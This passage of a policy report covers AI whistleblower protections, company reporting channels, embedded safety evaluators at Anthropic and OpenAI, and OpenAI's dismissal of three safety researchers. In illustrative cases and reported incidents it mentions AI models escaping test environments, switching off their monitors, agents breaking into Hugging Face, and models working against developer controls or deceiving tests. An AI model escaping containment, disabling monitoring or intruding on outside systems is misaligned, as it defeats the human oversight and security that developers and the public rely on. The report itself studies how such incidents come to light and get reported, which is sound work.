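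- She reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for instance because someone might destroy the evidence.

This gives authorities a deadline with consequences. US intelligence staff had no such deadline to rely on when their complaints stalled. It also makes early disclosure risky, because an engineer might sincerely think that a model's escape was an emergency, and a national court might decide two years later that she should have waited.

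The Directive does not let a contract waive these rights. A person who reports is not liable for breaking a confidentiality duty if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach of law. This protection can cover trade secrets, but not classified information. If she suffers harm after reporting and sues, the court presumes the employer was retaliating, and the employer has to prove otherwise.

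These rights are much easier to use for employees in Paris or Dublin than for those in San Francisco. An American engineer can send a report to the AI Office, but if her Californian employer dismisses her, a US court will apply US law. The AI Office can investigate whether the company complied with the AI Act, but it cannot reinstate her.

### The federal proposals

US staff may not be able to rely on state laws for long. Federal law can override SB 53, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to sue to overturn state AI regulations. A federal whistleblower law would protect staff in every state.

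Senator Grassley, two other Republicans and three Democrats introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025, and it went to the committee that handles labour law. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House. Section 2 defines what people may report. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

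Section 3 forbids employers to dismiss, demote, threaten, blacklist or otherwise punish someone for a lawful report. The report can go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with the power to act on it. A whistleblower who suffers retaliation must first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary has not made a final decision within 180 days, the whistleblower can sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The remedies include reinstatement, twice the lost pay with interest, and legal fees. No contract can waive these rights or force the whistleblower into arbitration first.

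The U.S. Senate text protects reports about a company's failure to respond to a danger, so a company could argue that an engineer who went straight to a regulator had no failure to report yet. The bill also protects only a "lawful" act and does not mention trade secrets. The existing immunity for disclosing trade secrets would not cover a report about a danger that breaks no law, so an employer could claim that such a report was unlawful if it contained trade secrets. Courts might well reject that argument, but one sentence extending the immunity to these reports would settle it.

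In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the protections their best chance of a vote, because Congress treats that bill as must-pass. They credited the amendment with adding contractors, but the original bill already covered them. A third proposal, a broad bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower provisions, which Sayidali and colleagues praised more cautiously. None of the three appears to have become law by early December 2026.

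### "Substantial and specific danger"

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal government employees. A 2010 federal appeals court case concerned Teresa Chambers, a former US Park Police chief who had warned a newspaper about understaffing. The court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a danger to be catastrophic before an employee may speak. This makes the federal bill broader than SB 53.

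The word "specific" still excludes many reports. Bullock and Arnold expect that the bill would probably not protect reports about highly speculative future harms. The statement "AI might one day escape human control" is unlikely to qualify, but "This model left its test environment on Tuesday through a flaw we have not fixed, and we plan to run it again on Friday" has a much better chance. Evan Hubinger's warning about human extinction describes an enormous danger but does not identify a particular failure that an official could investigate.

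### What the federal bills leave out

One of the three gaps Sayidali and colleagues identified is that the bills would let an employee defeat a confidentiality agreement after she had spoken, but would not punish a company for writing one. The agreement could therefore still frighten her into silence. They cite a March 2026 finding by the Government Accountability Office that sweeping agreements discourage reports even when courts would not enforce them, because employees do not know they are unenforceable. SB 53 already bans such agreements, but only for covered employees.

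The bills also protect only people whom the company pays. Some of the most useful testers are unpaid academics and independent researchers, and a company can punish them by closing their accounts. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that evaluators working under contract could be left out too. An evaluator whose salary comes from a testing organisation might not count as working for the lab. They add that the bill does not protect a report that a company has broken state AI law on its own. An engineer who told a federal agency about a breach of SB 53 would also need to show a substantial and specific danger.

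The third gap concerns equity. Staff at private companies often cannot sell their shares unless the company arranges a sale, so excluding a critic from the sale could cost her more than losing her salary. The bills forbid discrimination "in any other manner", which might cover this, but Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to say so explicitly. OpenAI's exit agreements are a good reason to settle the question in the law rather than leave it to a judge.

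### The case against broader protection

The industry groups that resisted SB 53 objected to the bill as a whole. According to the California State Assembly, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, while TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless amended. Anthropic supported it. The main complaints about broader whistleblower laws concern vagueness, trade secrets and overlap.

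Engineers often disagree about risk, and "substantial" has no numerical threshold. A manager who overrules a cautious colleague, then gives her a poor review for unrelated reasons, may have to defend the review in court. The federal bill makes this worse by covering employers in every industry and defining AI to include almost any software that learns from data. For example, a dispute about a hospital's scheduling software could end up before the Secretary of Labor. Congress could answer much of this objection by limiting the danger provision to frontier developers, but staff at other companies would then lose protection for reporting real hazards.

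The risk to trade secrets depends mostly on who receives the report. The US proposals do not protect leaks to the press or to competitors, and an agency can keep a report confidential. Congress is less secure, since the federal bill would let an engineer tell any of the 535 voting members, and the 2024 complaint about OpenAI's contracts reached a newspaper through a congressional source. Technical details would be safer with a short list of cleared committee staff.

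An engineer in California whose company has misled nobody and broken no promise can fall outside securities law, defence contracting law and state employment law. Opponents can also point out that lab staff already have protection under these laws. The laws do overlap, but they name different recipients, so it is easy to choose the wrong one. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* favours the federal bill over SB 53 because it protects more people and more kinds of disclosure while respecting employers' interests. Bullock and Arnold add that such a law is easy to obey, since a company complies by not retaliating. The overlap seems a better reason to write one clear federal rule than to leave the gap open.

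### An engineer outside the safety team

In an illustrative case, an engineer maintains the computers on which a large AI company tests its models. While looking into a slow network, she finds that a model escaped its test environment and posted a file on a public website. The model did not break into any other company's systems or hurt anyone. Her manager says no law required a report, and the team plans to run the same test again next week without fixing the flaw.

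| Route | Does it protect her? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's whistleblower rules | Probably not | Managing safety incidents is not part of her job |
| California's section 1102.5 | Only if she reasonably suspects a violation | What the company's framework and public statements say |
| New York's section 740, if she works there | Probably | Whether the danger is substantial and specific |
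| EU Directive, if she works there | Probably, if she suspects a breach of the AI Act | Whether she has reasonable grounds |
| The federal bill, if Congress passes it | Probably | Whether the company failed to respond properly |
| A reporter | Not under any of the US laws here; sometimes in the EU | Whether she meets the conditions for going public |

If she works in San Francisco, she should start by reading the company's published safety framework. Suppose the company promises there to test models with strong hacking skills only in isolated environments, and to fix any failure before testing continues. The network log would then give her reasonable cause to suspect a violation of SB 53. She can report it to the Attorney General under section 1102.5, even though the Act's own whistleblower rules don't cover her. The trade secret immunity should also cover a confidential report.

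If the framework says only that the company "takes containment seriously", she is in a much weaker position because she can't point to a broken promise. She could tell a colleague on the safety team, who is a covered employee, but that colleague would need reasonable cause to believe that the escape indicated a catastrophic risk. A model evading its developer's control is one of the three kinds of incident in the definition, but the colleague would still have to connect it to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. That might be possible if the model can attack power grids, but would be much harder if it posted a harmless file.

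In New York, the second test strengthens her case because she can point to a specific danger on a known date as well as a past accident. She still has to show that the danger is substantial, which depends on what the model could do if it escaped again. Since her manager knows about the flaw and has decided to proceed, she can probably go to a public body without raising the matter again. An email asking whether the company will fix the flaw before the next test, and the manager's reply, would help her prove later that the manager knew and went ahead anyway.

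In Paris, she could use the AI Office's tool that evening. Her company might reply that the AI Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. She has a reasonable answer if the model is a new version of one already on sale. She does not have to be right about the law to keep her protection. She should probably not call a newspaper the same day. The planned test might count as an imminent danger, but a harmless file is weak evidence of one, and the AI Office has a chance to ask the company about the flaw before the test begins.

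## Company channels and outside assessors

In San Francisco, the engineer's legal protection depends on how her company worded its safety framework. The company could remove this difficulty by waiving the confidentiality duty she owes it. It can appoint someone inside to take reports of any danger, whether or not it breaks a law, and it can let staff talk to an outside assessor. But it can also narrow or withdraw any permission it gave voluntarily.

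### Reporting inside the company

SB 53 requires large developers to give their safety staff an anonymous internal channel, but the companies write most of the detailed rules. According to AIWI, OpenAI was the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy by January 2026. OpenAI posted the policy on its website in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. The policy explains how to raise a concern, forbids retaliation and confirms that staff may report to government agencies such as the SEC. Employees can also use OpenAI's anonymous hotline at any hour.

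Anthropic had shared some details of its policy and committed to publishing the rest. In the October 2024 version of its safety framework, the company promised that staff could anonymously report breaches of the framework to the executive responsible for it. Reports about that executive would go to one or more board members.

The AI Safety Index, a regular comparison by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, scores companies on whether they have said publicly that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety reports.

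| Company | Whistleblowing policy in January 2026 | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Some details public, full publication promised | 10 |
| OpenAI | Published in full | 7 |
| Google | Not published in full | 7 |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | Not published in full | 0 |

These scores measure what the companies have said in public. Meta could have a generous internal policy and still score zero, and Anthropic's score of ten doesn't show how the company treats someone who reports. An employee still benefits from a published statement, because she can read it before telling anyone she has a concern and can quote it if her manager later objects.

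AIWI found three significant problems in OpenAI's policy. The promise not to retaliate may be voluntary, in which case an employee who suffered retaliation could not sue the company for breaking it. The policy also doesn't rule out using legal privilege to keep an investigation's records out of court. If the company's lawyers ran the investigation, an employee who was later dismissed might be unable to obtain the evidence that she had been right. Finally, it is unclear how independent the people who receive reports are of the legal department, human resources and senior executives, which an engineer would need to know before calling the hotline about a senior executive.

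### Asking an expert first

Many engineers will not be sure they have anything to report. A strange test result might be a serious warning or a fault in the test, and the colleagues who could tell the difference may work for the manager who dismissed it. Asking a friend at another lab could breach an engineer's contract.

AIWI runs a service that lets employees put questions to independent experts without revealing confidential facts. Its usefulness depends on how carefully employees word their questions. For example, an employee who writes "Our new model switched off its monitor in 12 of 100 trials" discloses a test result. The employee could instead ask, "If a model sometimes switched off its monitor, what harmless causes should one rule out first?", which discloses almost nothing and still lets an expert give a helpful answer.

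But the expert hears only part of the story and may reassure her wrongly. A very specific question can also reveal what she is hiding, particularly if only three or four companies could have run such a test. The expert only advises her and does not alert any overseer. The advice can help her decide whether to go further. AIWI also directs people to free legal advice, which she should take before she shares any facts.

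### METR at Anthropic

A hotline can only pass on what an employee says, but an embedded assessor can also check whether it is true. Embedded assessors are outside evaluators whose access to a company's staff and systems is similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company is using a model internally, and many depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model.

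In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models and training. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company equipment and workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can require it to redact some sensitive information.

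METR had worked for Anthropic on weaker terms before. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that Anthropic could have redacted any part of that review or stopped its publication. It did neither, and METR changed only minor wording and part of its method in response to the company's comments.

Two weeks later, Anthropic used its redaction rights on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

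The difference probably reflects what METR had seen. Jurkovic and colleagues had relied only on a written risk report, while the November team had extensive internal data. An assessor with deeper access learns more that the company may want to redact, so heavy redaction is not in itself a sign of bad faith. Anthropic's reason is also plausible, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help its competitors.

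METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, which a shorter report from the company would not have shown.

METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. The company's public risk report in August described a large speed-up from AI that had not yet doubled the pace of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below a factor of two but said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"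 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public wording was not false, so an employee who noticed the difference between the two versions would have had little to report to a regulator. An assessor who had read both versions could point out the difference without anyone at the company having to speak.

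The public still has to trust METR's judgement without seeing the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, so assessors, unlike financial auditors, have no agreed standard to apply. Other researchers need to see the evidence to develop one. A company could meet part of this objection by giving the unredacted report to a regulator whose experts could check the reasoning, but other researchers still wouldn't see the evidence.

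### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman called employee-like access "a great idea" on 12 September and promised that OpenAI would offer it too. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, each with a separate task.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers' controls in training, tests or internal use, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, after OpenAI has requested redactions |
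| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), then probably the company's monitoring | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and cheating | A report on released models only, after redaction |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

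Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

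Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the organization's access during the six-week project is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

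Transluce will also see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. This is a serious restriction, since the employees who spoke to Mills were most afraid of unreleased models. Transluce will give its complete findings, including those it can't publish, to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety for the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company.

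Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thought OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners for valuable work, but that the arrangement fell well short of Altman's promise. Both judgements seem fair. Access to training records is an improvement, since before 2026 outside testers mostly saw models shortly before release. But an assessor with one assigned task can easily miss a danger elsewhere in the company.

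### Can employees talk to the assessors?

An employee could tell an assessor where to look, and the assessor could then find the evidence in company records. Neither California's SB 53 nor the trade secret immunity lists private assessors as recipients of protected disclosures, so the employee's protection depends almost entirely on the company's permission.

OpenAI restricts employees' contact with outside assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the company has approved a list of employees who may speak to Apollo. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. OpenAI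 replied that assessors may ask to speak to people who are not on the list, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Under a second rule, Apollo may not publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

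A hypothetical case shows how the two rules work together. An engineer who is not on the approved list tells an Apollo researcher over lunch that someone switched off the monitoring software for a weekend in March. The researcher has to bring in OpenAI before asking her for details, so the company learns that somebody has raised the subject and may well learn who. Apollo can then ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If the company refuses, Apollo can publish the refusal. Readers would then know that something was in dispute but not what, much as they would with a lapsed canary. Apollo might do better to search the March monitoring records, if it has access to them, because finding the gap there would mean it no longer needed the engineer or the attestation.

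OpenAI has some justification for the attestation rule, because employees repeat rumours and an assessor who published one could harm the company and individual staff. The duty to involve OpenAI before a conversation is much harder to defend, because it exposes the employees who most need privacy, and the attestation rule alone would prevent Apollo from publishing rumours.

METR's *How we protect confidential information*, in the words of its own policy, is strict about what happens to such information afterwards.

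METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved learn about a company's unreleased models, which they discuss by codename. These precautions lower the risk that a tip leaks.

The assessors' published terms mainly cover publication, with much less on disclosure to governments. Transluce names the board committee as the recipient of its unredacted findings and mentions no public authority. METR states on its website that it gives technical help to the EU's AI Office and works with the UK's AI Security Institute, but general cooperation does not entitle it to hand over a particular company's secrets. If an assessor's researcher suspected a crime, the trade secret immunity would probably cover her confidential report to a US official, just as it covers an employee's. It would not cover a report about a danger that broke no law. An agreement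 could fix this by letting assessors report any serious and urgent danger to a named agency.

### The OpenAI dismissals

The risk of talking to outsiders became public around 1 October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the company had let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the incident. Korbak was the technical point of contact for that investigation, and Balesni also worked on it. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

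The dismissals came about two days after OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with an independent evaluator. Koch and his two co-authors, who help AI whistleblowers, argued that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had acted within the working norms of the time, and that if normal conduct had become grounds for dismissal, everyone was "left guessing where the line is". OpenAI answered the next day. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Chan (2026) reports that the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies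 on handling sensitive information".

The two sides disagree about nearly everything, but they agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and gave the handling of sensitive information as its reason. They also agree, at least on paper, on what should happen next. A memo from an OpenAI research leader, which the company showed to Huo, said that it "strongly" supported the researchers' recommendations, including continued work with outside evaluators.

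| Question | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What was the reason? | Korbak was told it was how he communicated with METR; Balesni, that he spoke too much to outside safety groups; Wang, that she had opened an executive's email | All three broke the rules more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator |
| Did they leak secrets? | Balesni says he never shared the company's intellectual property, and all three deny being the source of a press leak | They mishandled sensitive information |
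| Were the rules clear? | No, because the company had treated the same conduct as normal | Yes |
| Was it punishment for speaking up? | Yes | No, the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns |

Wang's case fits parts of both accounts. She said she had once needed access to the executive's inbox for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove that access. According to Koch and his co-authors, she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes. This supports OpenAI's statement that the dismissals were not only about METR. But if her account is complete, dismissal was a very harsh response to an error that the IT department had made possible.

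Balesni's job also required outside contact. He was working on a commitment between companies to keep AI systems' reasoning readable by people, and the letter says he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. OpenAI might reply that he was not entitled to decide on his own which details were sensitive. Whether that reply is fair depends on what OpenAI's policy said and whether anyone had approved his approach. Neither side has published evidence that would settle this.

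OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish its evidence, such as protecting the privacy of other staff or the secrets it says the three mishandled. But those reasons do not explain why it would withhold the details from the people it was dismissing. If, as Korbak says, he received no specifics, he could not correct a mistake or show that a manager had approved what he did.

Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its relationship with METR, but METR was among the four assessors OpenAI announced in November. Still, the new rules on who may speak to Apollo suggest that the company wanted tighter control over outside contact. Korbak wrote that OpenAI was quietly retreating from Altman's promise. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

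### A written rule on contact

A clear rule, agreed before the Hugging Face investigation began, could have settled much of this dispute. It would need five parts:

1. Any employee may tell an embedded assessor about a safety concern without informing a manager. She may describe test results and incidents, but may not hand over model weights, source code, attack prompts or customers' data.
2. People whose job is to work with an assessor receive a written list of the subjects and records they may share.
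3. An employee who is unsure about a document can ask a named officer, who must answer in writing within two working days.
4. An employee who opens something by accident and reports it within a day will not lose her job for that alone.
5. Before the company dismisses anyone who has dealt with an assessor in the past year, it gives that person its reasons in writing, and a director who is independent of management reviews them.

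Under the second part, Korbak and OpenAI could have compared his messages to METR with the list. The third part would have produced a record of whether anyone had approved Balesni's edited materials. The fourth part would have covered Wang if the email was the only complaint against her, but a rule that covered only contact with assessors would not have helped her.

No written rule can prove why a company dismissed someone. People who handle sensitive files every day will eventually break some minor rule, so a company that wanted to remove a critic could search her record for a breach. The reviewing director should therefore ask how the company had treated other employees who did the same thing. If ten people had shared similar documents and the company dismissed only the outspoken one, the breach would be a poor explanation.

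### How a company could weaken these channels

The people a complaint is about may control the channel that receives it. At OpenAI, the last resort for both employees and assessors is a committee of the Foundation's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website, points out that only two of that board's 11 members are not also on the company's board. One of the two is Paul Christiano, who proposed underlined statements and joined in September 2026. A director on both boards would have to judge a complaint that might delay a profitable launch. Sending such complaints only to directors who are not on the company's board would reduce the conflict, though two people could not handle many.

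A company can also redact evidence because it is embarrassing and call it commercially sensitive. Apollo's terms forbid this, but Apollo may struggle to prove a violation on its own, since almost any detail about a frontier model could help a competitor. An independent reader with access to both versions, such as a retired judge or a regulator's technical staff, could decide disputed cases. The assessor should also be free to publish the number of redactions and the reason given for each.

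An assessor with a narrow task can miss a problem even if the company redacts nothing. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within it, but a dangerous model might come from a smaller run. It is harder for a company to steer an assessor who may follow a lead into other parts of the company. If the company refuses to allow this, the assessor should be able to publish the refusal, as Transluce can.

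The company may be able to see who talks to the assessors. METR at Anthropic and Transluce at OpenAI both use company-supplied equipment, and an employer can usually log activity on its own devices. Random interviews would give employees some cover, because they would not have to ask for a meeting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 150 people can see test results and nine of them saw a failed test. If the assessor chooses 30 of the 150 at random for private interviews, there is about an 87% chance that at least one of the nine will be included. If the company chooses the 30, it can leave out all nine.

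Assessors may also soften their findings to keep their access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The comparison with bank supervisors is therefore weak, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Gyges also cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

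METR has some protection against this pressure. Donations fund it, though AI companies give it free access to their models. It also publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold within weeks of starting work inside the company. But that is only one disagreement, and METR still judged the overall risk to be low. A finding that would delay a major release would strain the relationship more. Anthropic could make such a finding easier to publish by guaranteeing METR's access for a fixed period and giving several months' public notice before ending it.
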